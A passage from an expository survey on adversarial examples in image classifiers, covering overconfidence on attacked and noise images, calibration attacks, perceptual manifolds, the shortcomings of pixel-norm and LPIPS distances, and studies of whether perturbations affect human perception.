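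Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on clean and attacked pictures. Its average confidence was 94.9% on clean test pictures and 100.0% after 80 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.1, or about 25 pixel levels. When a clean picture and an attacked one were compared at random, the network was more confident about the clean one only 3.4% of the time. A rule that rejected low-confidence answers would therefore have rejected the clean pictures first.

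Smaller budgets have the same effect, but it is weaker. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) found that with a budget of 2 levels, the clean picture had higher confidence than the attacked one 37% of the time. A score based on whether the prediction survives six mild changes, such as a slight rotation or blur, ranked the clean picture higher 83% of the time. On ordinary pictures, however, confidence was better for spotting mistakes in every family of models tested. An attacker who knew about the consistency check could also evade it, although the attack then succeeded much less often.

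### Calibration is an average over ordinary pictures

A classifier is calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measured miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sorted test pictures into bins by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of pictures in each bin. Suppose one bin has 60 pictures with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and the only other bin has 40 pictures with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%. The error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

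Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were overconfident, unlike the small networks of a decade before. Once a network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly, further training can lower the cross-entropy by making the logits larger, as in the doubled row of the table. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant chosen on held-out pictures, was usually the most effective remedy they found. Dividing the logits 4, 2 and 0 by 2 brings the confidence back to 66.5% without changing the label. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) applies the same correction when comparing newer networks, because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends.

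A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy on average over pictures from the same source as the test set. Attacked pictures almost never occur in that source by chance, so a classifier could be perfectly calibrated on photographs and still be wrong with 99% confidence on an attacked version of each one.

An attacker can also ruin calibration without changing any predicted labels. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that raises the cross-entropy as far as possible while keeping the predicted label the same. This lowers the model's confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones. With a budget of 2 levels, the attack raised the calibration error of a 50-layer ImageNet network from 3.7% to 47.2%, and monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

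With adversarial training, an ImageNet network's calibration error rose only from 9.0% to at most 13.5% at that budget. But on CIFAR-10, the error on unattacked pictures was 20.7% after adversarial training, compared with 3.1% after ordinary training. The adversarially trained network was probably underconfident, because an attack that raised its confidence in its own answers reduced the error to 11.9%. Emde and colleagues also derived bounds on how much ℓ2 perturbations can worsen calibration, and *CalCErt* (2026) does the same for medical image classifiers.

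### Confident answers to meaningless pictures

An attacker can start from random noise instead of a photograph. In an appendix to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and his co-authors tested MNIST classifiers on 10,000 arrays of random noise. They counted any probability above 50% as an error, since the noise showed no digit.

| Classifier | Error rate on noise | Average confidence in errors |
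|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no score for each digit | 68% | 87.9% |
| Shallow softmax | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network | 0% | None |

The network in the second row scores each digit separately, so it can reject an image by giving every digit a score near zero. It still gave some digit a high score on two-thirds of the noise images, so the lack of a "none of these" option is only part of the problem.

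The noise in this experiment was unlike any real picture, because its values came from a bell curve centred on zero, so half of them were negative. Hein and colleagues instead used smoothed noise within the valid pixel range. The average confidence on this noise was only 46.3% for an ordinary MNIST network and 82.5% for their CIFAR-10 network. PGD with a budget of 0.3 then raised both figures to 100.0%, and the altered pictures still looked like noise.

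Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced "fooling images", mostly without gradients. They started with random pictures, altered them at random, and kept any picture that received the highest score so far for one of the classes. Within 50 rounds, an MNIST network labelled unrecognisable pictures as digits with 99.99% confidence. A version of AlexNet was harder to fool when the pixels changed independently. Its median confidence was 21.6% after 20,000 rounds, though it reached at least 99% for 45 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

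The search worked much better when it built pictures from simple mathematical patterns with symmetry and repetition, reaching a median confidence of 88.1% on AlexNet after 5,000 rounds. These pictures often contained a fragment typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" or orange on blue for "starfish". A person would not have named the object, but could often see the connection after reading the label. To score highly, a picture needs only the features that separate its class from the other 999, not a whole object.

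Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the networks with an extra class for fooling images and ran the search again. For AlexNet, the median confidence fell to 11.7%. Part of this drop came from recognising the generator's style, since the retrained network also assigned the fooling class to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures people had made with the same generator. On MNIST, the extra class did not help. After 15 rounds of retraining, the search still found new pictures that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

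*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* suggests that classifiers can be confident about unrecognizable images because they learn only to divide the space of pictures among their labels. Every possible picture falls into some label's region, and one deep inside a region gets high confidence even if it is nothing like the training pictures. The paper suggests that a model that also learned how probable each picture is could lower its confidence on improbable ones. The evidence available in 2014 was discouraging. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that a model of this kind misclassified 97.5% of FGSM examples on MNIST, although that experiment altered real digits and did not test unrecognizable images.

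### Far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, become arbitrarily confident far from the training data. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

When almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it moves in a straight line, crosses a finite number of regions, and eventually stays in one. From then on every logit changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the fastest-rising logit and the others keeps growing. With two classes and a logit gap of 0.2α, for example, the confidence is 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50, and it approaches 100% as α grows. The only condition is that no two labels have identical weights within the final region.

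Temperature scaling only delays this. Dividing the logits by 5 means α has to be five times larger to reach the same confidence. Hein and colleagues proved the opposite for radial basis function networks, whose class probabilities become nearly equal far from the data.

The theorem does not directly apply to pictures, whose pixel values cannot exceed 1. To test whether the effect still occurs, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until their CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then clipped the values back to the valid range. The network remained more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the clipped pictures. Valid pictures therefore seem able to produce the high confidence that the theorem describes, although the theorem does not guarantee it.

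Training can reduce the problem within the valid range. Hein and colleagues trained networks to assign equal probability to every label when shown noise, including noise that PGD had altered to raise their confidence. On CIFAR-10, this cut average confidence on attacked noise from 100% to 11.2% without increasing the error rate on test photographs. It also lowered confidence on attacked photographs from 100% to 63.3%, but confidence then distinguished them from clean ones only about as well as chance. The training did not reduce confidence on unfamiliar objects. Average confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, was 76.4% with or without it.

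### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how much of the space of possible images a network confidently assigns to one class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. For images with D pixel values between 0 and 1, and a class c, it is

{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to c. To draw a sample, they start from an image of random noise, repeatedly move it along the gradient that raises ln p(c | x), and clip every value to the valid range. They stop when the probability passes 90%. This is much like a targeted PGD attack with no budget.

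They estimated the dimension of the set from up to a million samples, in two ways. The participation ratio starts with the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on of the samples along D perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation along one is uncorrelated with variation along the others:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three equal variances, with all others zero, give a ratio of 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

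The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a set with many dimensions, the two distances are almost equal. In d dimensions, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. This method underestimates the dimension when there are too few samples, and the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension, so the results for high-dimensional sets are lower bounds.

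| Set of images for one class | Pixel values | Participation ratio | Neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | About 10 | About 20 |
| Perceptual manifold, ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Perceptual manifold, most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | About 250 | About 150 |
| ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | About 20 | Not measured |
| Perceptual manifold, ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | Over 130,000 | Not measured |

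Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently assign to a class exponentially many images that people would not put there. They call this "exponential misalignment" and propose that it causes adversarial examples. If the set of images that a network confidently labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction, any photograph of a dog should be close to it.

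They illustrate the argument with a simple model in which the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid, a stretched ball, at a random position. The average squared ℓ2 distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + [ max(0, √(d/6) − R) ]²

where R is a typical radius. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds one-sixth to the squared distance. With D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a set with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all of them. For comparison, two random images are 512 apart by the same measure.

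The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while a perturbation that changes every CIFAR-10 value by the full 8 levels has a length of only 1.74. In real networks, the squared distance fell towards zero as the dimension rose. Dimension alone cannot explain why the sets come that close.

### The same measurement on CLIP

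CLIP is a model trained on captioned pictures to give an image and its description similar lists of numbers. Salvatore and colleagues defined its perceptual manifold for a caption as all images whose similarity to the caption is at least 0.6, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With full-size images, the manifold's participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions it spans, exceeded 135,000 out of 150,528. The ratio was just as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom", and the images sampled for both looked like noise.

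This similarity score does not depend on rival labels, so the result supports the conclusion from the MNIST noise test that softmax's forced choice is not the whole explanation. The threshold is odd, though, because it excludes practically every real photograph of a bedroom from the "bedroom" set. Photographs that match a simple caption usually score about 0.3.

### How strong the evidence is

If high dimension causes adversarial examples, more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions, and those manifolds should be further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, and again in a smaller group of ImageNet networks. Samples from the manifolds of a network with 43% robust accuracy all looked like noise, but a few from a network with 71% were recognisable as a horse, a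 dog or a deer. These came from the classes whose manifolds had the fewest dimensions.

These are correlations, and no network in the comparison had been trained specifically to have a low-dimensional perceptual manifold. Adversarial training teaches a network not to call a slightly altered dog a cat. That could both increase robustness and shrink the "cat" set, without either causing the other.

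The fixed 90% threshold may exaggerate the trend. Robust networks typically have 60% to 70% confidence on CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often above 95%. The threshold therefore includes most images for an ordinary network but only unusually high-scoring ones for a robust network.

Starting from noise also affects the measurement. An ordinary network needs only a tiny change to label noise "cat" with 90% confidence, so the samples remain almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,060. The ratio measured for the "cat" samples is good evidence that the "cat" set passes close to nearly every noise image, but weak evidence about the set's shape elsewhere. Starting the search from plain grey pictures could give a very different ratio.

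The comparison with people is also incomplete, because Salvatore and colleagues used a collection of cat photographs rather than measuring which images a person would accept as a cat. The collection is a much smaller set, which leaves out drawings and visibly grainy photographs, for example. People still see a cat after faint noise has changed every pixel value independently, so the human set also has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense. The network's set is surely far larger, since it includes images that look like static, but the difference between 10 and 3,060 does not measure how much larger.

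*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study that shares two researchers with that paper, found a correlation in the opposite direction. It searched random flat slices of the space of images for an image that the network assigned to a chosen class with at least 50% confidence. If slices with only a few dimensions usually contain one, the set of all such images must have nearly as many dimensions as the whole space. By this method too, the sets for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had more than 3,000 of the 3,072 dimensions. But networks whose sets had more dimensions were more robust to random noise and to common kinds of image damage, and networks trained on more data also had sets with more dimensions. The two papers' correlations can both hold, because resisting random noise is different from resisting an attack. However, a network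 does not necessarily become more reliable as its perceptual manifolds lose dimensions.

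## Why pixel distance is a poor measure of what people see

Robust accuracy covers only attacks within a budget, so it reflects human perception only if pictures within the budget look alike and pictures outside it look different. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that the max-norm box is only a stand-in for perceptual similarity. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, explains that researchers use norms because they are easy to program and to study mathematically. But a norm can place pictures that look the same far apart and pictures that look different close together.

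### Similar pictures that are far apart

Suppose the left half of a 32 by 32 picture is black and the right half is white. A person would hardly notice if the picture shifted sideways by one pixel. But the shift changes all 32 × 3 = 96 values in one column by the full scale. The max norm of the change is 1, the largest possible, and the ℓ2 norm is √96, or about 9.8, almost 20 times the usual budget of 0.5.

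Small rotations and shifts also produce large pixel distances in real photographs. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) measured the distances for two CIFAR-10 pictures that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted, causing a network to label a dog "cat" and a horse "truck". In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed. The ℓ2 distance was at least 15.83, and the largest single change was at least 0.87, about 28 times the usual limit of 8/255.

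Training against max-norm attacks does not close the gap between model scores and human perception. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that networks trained this way still fail on small rotations and shifts.

### Close pictures that look different

A norm also doesn't depend on where the changes are, so moving them to different pixels leaves it the same, even though they may become much easier or harder for a person to see. A change of 8 levels scattered over grass disappears into the texture, while the same change in the shape of a letter on a clear sky may be visible.

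Goodfellow looked for pairs of MNIST digits that are close together but belong to different classes, and found a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart in the ℓ2 norm. Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.3 gives a larger ℓ2 distance, 8.4, yet people can usually still read the digit. The max norm matches perception better here, because the 7 and the 9 are 0.996 apart and the changed digit is only 0.3 from the original.

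The max norm also has limits. A budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any picture grey, and much smaller budgets can be too large for photographs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that noise of up to 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable.

Sharif and colleagues tested how much the arrangement of the changes matters to people. They recruited 399 participants online and asked each one to sort 25 pictures into ten categories. One group saw unaltered pictures. The other two saw pictures that fooled Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained networks, with perturbations of about the same size. The researchers tried to keep one group's pictures looking like the originals and to make the other group's pictures mislead people too. The first row of the table covers perturbations limited by the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 norm).

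| Size of change | Dataset | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, change made to look similar | Accuracy, change made to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 5% of pixels | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2 distance of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Max norm of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A researcher made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor. Participants labelled them with an average confidence of 4.19 out of 5, so they evidently saw a different digit. Confidence on the misleading photographs was only about 3, so many of those had probably just become hard to recognise.

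The CIFAR-10 budgets in this study were large. A max norm of 0.1 is over three times the usual 8/255, and an ℓ2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. The results do not show that an attacker can change what people see within the standard budgets, and Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impossible at lower limits. They also tested whether people could choose the right category, which is easier than noticing that a picture has changed.

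Small-budget tests are still useful despite these problems, although a low robust accuracy is more informative than a high one. Carlini and colleagues call norm limits "highly limited", but argue that a classifier that fails within them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, who have more options.

### When the picture changes and the answer does not

An invariance-based adversarial example changes a person's answer but not the classifier's, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) with a network that can run backwards. The network turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers without losing information. It uses the first 1,000 numbers as logits for the ImageNet classes and ignores the rest when classifying.

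The researchers took the logits from one picture and the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second picture but had exactly the logits of the first. They could combine almost any image content with any set of logits, even though the network's error rate of 29.5% was similar to that of common networks of the time. A gradient-based version of the attack also worked on ResNet-152, a standard 152-layer network, though the logits matched only approximately.

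Jacobsen and colleagues blamed cross-entropy training, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using everything in the image that bears on the label. To test this, they added a single pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that gave away the digit's class. A standard network learned to rely on the pixel and largely ignore the digit. It made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of test digits without the pixel.

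Their remedy is to train a second classifier to predict the label from the unused numbers, and to train the main network to make that prediction fail. This pushes information about the class into the logits. It cut the reversible network's error on digits without the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%, which is still high.

The reversible-network attack doesn't limit how much the pixels can change, so it is less surprising that the picture can change completely. Without a limit, an attacker could replace an 8 with any other digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports, within the usual norm limits, invariance-based examples, in which the image's content changes but the classifier's label doesn't. It also finds that classifiers trained to be robust within those limits are more vulnerable to these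 examples than undefended ones.

### Why a larger training budget can make this worse

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains why pixel distance is a poor measure of what people see. For a given picture, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that makes people see another class. If the norm used to measure size does not match human perception, some larger changes leave the class the same. A classifier trained to withstand changes up to ε* can still be fooled by those larger changes. Raising that limit in training protects it against more of them, but also teaches it to keep its answer when the class has changed.

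In one example, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple takes an ℓ2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. If a classifier ignores every change of that size, it will miss the pineapple, but otherwise it may be fooled by changes that nobody can see.

The researchers tested the argument on MNIST because it was the only dataset on which classifiers withstood large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, an algorithm slightly rotated and shifted digits of other classes, chose the one closest to the original, and used it to alter the original within the perturbation limit. One of them also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and ordinary digits. The table shows how often at least 70% of these people agreed on a new label.

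| Max-norm budget | Altered by | New label for people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Algorithm | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Algorithm | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 therefore allows some changes that alter which digit people see. When people saw a new digit at that budget, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while Mądry and colleagues' network, trained on PGD examples with the same budget, never did. That comparison used few pictures, but the researchers also trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the training budget grew. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

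A network can be provably robust to pixel changes and still disagree with people about what an image shows. One network was proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the algorithm, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the label stays the same, and on many of these digits the label should have changed.

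Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this failure because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and the altered digits are unlike anything in the test set. Tramèr and colleagues found that rotating and shifting the training digits made robust networks agree with people more often, though still less often than an undefended network did.

There is less evidence for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a max-norm change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class, and changes of 32/255 made CIFAR-10 pictures look more like another class. Both changes are larger than the standard budgets for those datasets, so the trade-off probably matters less there than on MNIST. It would matter more if researchers raised the budgets as classifiers improved.

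### Large changes that leave the label alone

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies the same kind of failure with much larger changes. Its attack modifies PGD and aims to produce a picture that people cannot recognise but that the network still labels correctly. Each step lowers the loss for the true label instead of raising it, and the projection keeps the picture at least a minimum ℓ2 distance from the original instead of within a maximum distance.

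Borji attacked an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, using only pictures it had classified correctly. A second network with a different design, and five people in a pilot study, then tried to classify the altered pictures. The last column gives results for people shown random noise of the same size.

| ℓ2 distance | Attacked network | Second network | People | People, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
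| 0 | 100% | 93% | 85% | 85% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 64% | 37% | 44% |
| 16 | 100% | 48.5% | 8% | 5% |

An ℓ2 distance of 16 is a typical change of about 74 levels per pixel value. At that distance, people chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time, while the attacked network remained almost 100% confident. Methods that detect unusual pictures by the network's low confidence caught none of the attacked pictures. A method that compared the network's internal values with those for ordinary pictures caught all of them, until the attack took that method into account.

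The pilot is too small to give precise figures for people, with only 12 judgements of the attacked pictures at the largest distance. It also does not show that the attack impairs people's judgements more than random noise does. Noise clearly hurt the second network more than the attack did, cutting its accuracy to 14.5% at a distance of 16. The attacked network's certainty is more striking than the damage to the picture.

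These pictures also differ from the altered MNIST digits, because they become unreadable instead of turning into another class. Near-total confidence in the original label is clearly wrong, even if the label itself may not be. Adversarial training did not help, because a network with 45% robust accuracy under PGD still kept its label on every attacked picture at the largest distance. This is unsurprising, since adversarial training rewards a network for keeping its label when the picture changes.

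### Distances learned by neural networks

Researchers have tried to replace pixel norms with measures closer to human vision. An early one, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and structure, and gives identical images a score of 1. Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM, like pixel norms, can rate similar-looking images as different and different-looking images as similar. The slightly rotated horse scored 0.36 against the original, while two pictures of different animals scored 0.89.

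Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares what happens inside a trained image classifier when it processes the two pictures. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute it as follows:

1. Run both pictures through the network and record the values that each layer produces at every position.
2. Rescale the list of values at each position to length 1.
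3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions.
4. Join all the values into one long list per picture, and take the ℓ2 distance between the two lists.

Suppose a layer has 100 positions with two values at each. If the values at one position are (3, 4) for one picture and (4, 3) for the other, rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. If only that position differs, the layer contributes 0.028 to the distance. If all 100 differ this way, it contributes 0.28. The values (6, 8) would count as identical to (3, 4) because only their proportions matter. The original version of LPIPS also weights the values to match human judgements.

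An attack within an LPIPS limit is harder to compute than PGD, because the sign of the gradient no longer gives the best step. Laidlaw and colleagues developed one attack that approximates the best step and then moves the picture back within the limit. A second attack, usually the stronger one, replaces the limit with a penalty and maximises

logit margin − λ · max(0, d − ε)

where d is the LPIPS distance from the original. The penalty is zero within the limit and grows steadily beyond it, and the attack adjusts λ until the picture meets the limit. On a 100-class portion of ImageNet, it cut the accuracy of the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4%.

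They then trained a classifier on examples from a faster version of this attack and tested it against five other attacks: max-norm, ℓ2, small spatial distortions, recolouring and changes to JPEG compression. A picture counted as safe only if all five attacks failed. The perceptually trained classifier was safe on 32.5% of pictures, compared with 12.3% after ℓ2 training and 0.5% after max-norm training, although it had not trained on any of the five attacks. In an online study, LPIPS also correlated well with people's judgements of how visible seven kinds of perturbation were. This is the best evidence here that a better distance measure can produce broader robustness.

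But LPIPS depends on a neural network, so an attacker can target the distance itself. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for small pixel changes that made the LPIPS distance as large as possible. With a max-norm budget of 0.05, or about 13 levels, nearly every picture ended up at an LPIPS distance of more than 0.5 from its original. People should be able to see the difference at that distance, but the pictures looked almost unchanged to the researchers.

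R-LPIPS is a version of the LPIPS distance trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust. One test measures how often a distance matches people's judgments about which of two distorted pictures is closer to the original. For distortions made by neural networks, a max-norm attack of 8/255 on one of the two pictures cut LPIPS's score from 83.5% to 68.4%. R-LPIPS's score fell from 83.0% to 74.8%, so it was more robust but still vulnerable.

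Ghazanfari and colleagues also used R-LPIPS to set the limit for attacks on two of Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptually trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. The stronger attack had reduced their accuracy to 2.1% and 9.8% under an LPIPS limit of 0.5, and it reduced their accuracy to 0.0% and 0.2% under an R-LPIPS limit of 0.5. The two limits may not be equivalent, because R-LPIPS tends to give smaller distances, so the same number could allow larger changes. Ghazanfari and colleagues supported their claim that people could not see these changes with sample pictures instead of a study.

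Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a distance that always matches human judgement is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed pictures that people label alike closer together than pictures they label differently, anyone could classify a new picture perfectly by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the nearest. A distance can be useful without being perfect, but any mismatch with human judgement leaves room for one of the two errors.

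## Whether the same perturbations affect people

People still see a panda in the altered panda photograph, but such perturbations could affect people in several ways. They might notice that someone has altered the picture. They might lean slightly towards the attacker's label when they have to choose one, whether or not they notice a change. Or they might mistake the object for something else, such as a panda for a gibbon. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. For example, someone can notice grain all over a photograph of a cat and still be just as sure that it shows a cat.

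### Whether people notice the change

People who look for a change can often see perturbations at budgets that researchers call imperceptible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people judged whether pictures had been perturbed, with budgets from 1 to 8 levels. The instructions gave 8 levels, the standard CIFAR-10 budget, as the example of a highly perturbed picture, and 1 level as the example of a hard-to-spot change.

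*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested whether people could detect an attack on vision-language models. Participants saw 25 attacked and 25 clean pictures in random order and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". They flagged 42% of the attacked pictures at a perturbation budget of 16 levels and 27.4% at 8 levels. These figures overstate how well people detected the attack, because participants also flagged some clean pictures, and did so more often in the 8-level test.

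Visibility also depends on the attack. In a second test, ten people saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16 levels. They believed that half the pictures were clean and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack but only about 30% from each of two others.

### A glimpse of a cat or a dog

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues ran the first thorough test of whether perturbations made for networks affect people's answers. Their 38 participants sorted ImageNet pictures into one of two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns that interrupted further processing of it. Participants made some mistakes at this speed even on unperturbed pictures, so a small additional effect could show up in the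 error rate.

The researchers ran a targeted version of the basic iterative method against ten networks at once, hoping that a perturbation that fooled all ten would also fool a person. They blurred the networks' input increasingly towards the edges, much as human vision blurs away from the centre of gaze, and kept only pictures that fooled all ten networks. Each pixel could change by up to 32 levels, enough for participants to see the perturbation on the screen.

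Any noise can make a picture harder to recognise, so a rise in errors alone would not prove much. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped perturbation has the same pixel changes, size and texture, but no longer lines up with the cat's ears or the snake's outline. The researchers also tested two networks that they had not used to make the attack. Flipped perturbations changed these networks' predictions on at most about 1.5% of pictures, while unflipped ones fooled them on 57% to 89%.

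People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on the flipped controls. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. Not everyone showed this difference. With cats and dogs, for example, 22 of 35 participants did.

The flipped control does not rule out that the attack might simply cover the parts of a picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped version covers less useful parts. Elsayed and colleagues addressed this with pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an airplane perturbed towards "dog" or "cat" with a budget of 40 levels. Hiding part of an airplane would not generally favor either answer. Participants nevertheless chose the attacker's label more often than chance for all three pairs of classes.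 The bias was clear in their quicker answers but not in the slowest third.

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the attack fooled people in a hurry but generally not people with unlimited time. In a later version of the cat and dog test with no time limit, 50 participants had an error rate of 13.5% on attacked pictures and 8.9% on the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that hidden details may therefore explain part of the original increase in errors, though this would not explain the choices between two wrong labels.

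### Guessing what the machine saw

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can guess which label a network gave to an adversarial image. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people recruited online. Each picture stayed on the screen until the participant answered. In most of the experiments, participants guessed the machine's label, but in one they answered the question "What is this?"

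The pictures came from existing attacks, and none used a small max-norm perturbation of the kind that FGSM and PGD produce. Four experiments used patterned fooling images that AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects, and a fifth used images like television static. The rest used digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with misleading textures. The table gives the average agreement with the machine, as calculated by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

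| Pictures | Choice | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns | Machine's label among 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling patterns | "What is this?", 48 labels | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static | Which of 8 pictures fits a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | Nine digits, excluding the original | 16.0% | 11.1% |
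| Noisy corner patch | Machine's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured objects | Machine's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance. In the first 48-label experiment that share was 88%, but chance was one match in 48 trials, so a participant with two matches counted as agreeing. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that the same method would give 45% agreement for blindfolded participants. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on half of the pictures.

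Dujmović and colleagues also ran five experiments. In the first, 200 people labelled ten of the fooling patterns, choosing from four labels for each. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the researchers picked wrong labels that shared an obvious feature with the picture, this fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For example, a network had classified a picture containing a bright orange curve as "volcano" with more than 99% confidence, out of all 1,000 ImageNet labels. People could use the curve to rule out most random labels, but not to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

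People's agreement with the network also depended on the picture. Agreement could fall below chance when the fooling patterns were replaced with others that the network had labelled just as confidently. It was no better than chance for images of static that Dujmović and colleagues generated. Even pictures that fooled at least nine of ten networks produced below-chance agreement when the alternative labels were well chosen.

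The reply shows that people and networks interpret these pictures very differently, but the agreement that Zhou and Firestone found with random labels still stands. They explained it by noting that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A classifier has to give the best-fitting label in either case, and so did the participants. Zhou and Firestone also doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the panda photograph, even in a forced choice.

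### How a forced choice reveals a weak effect

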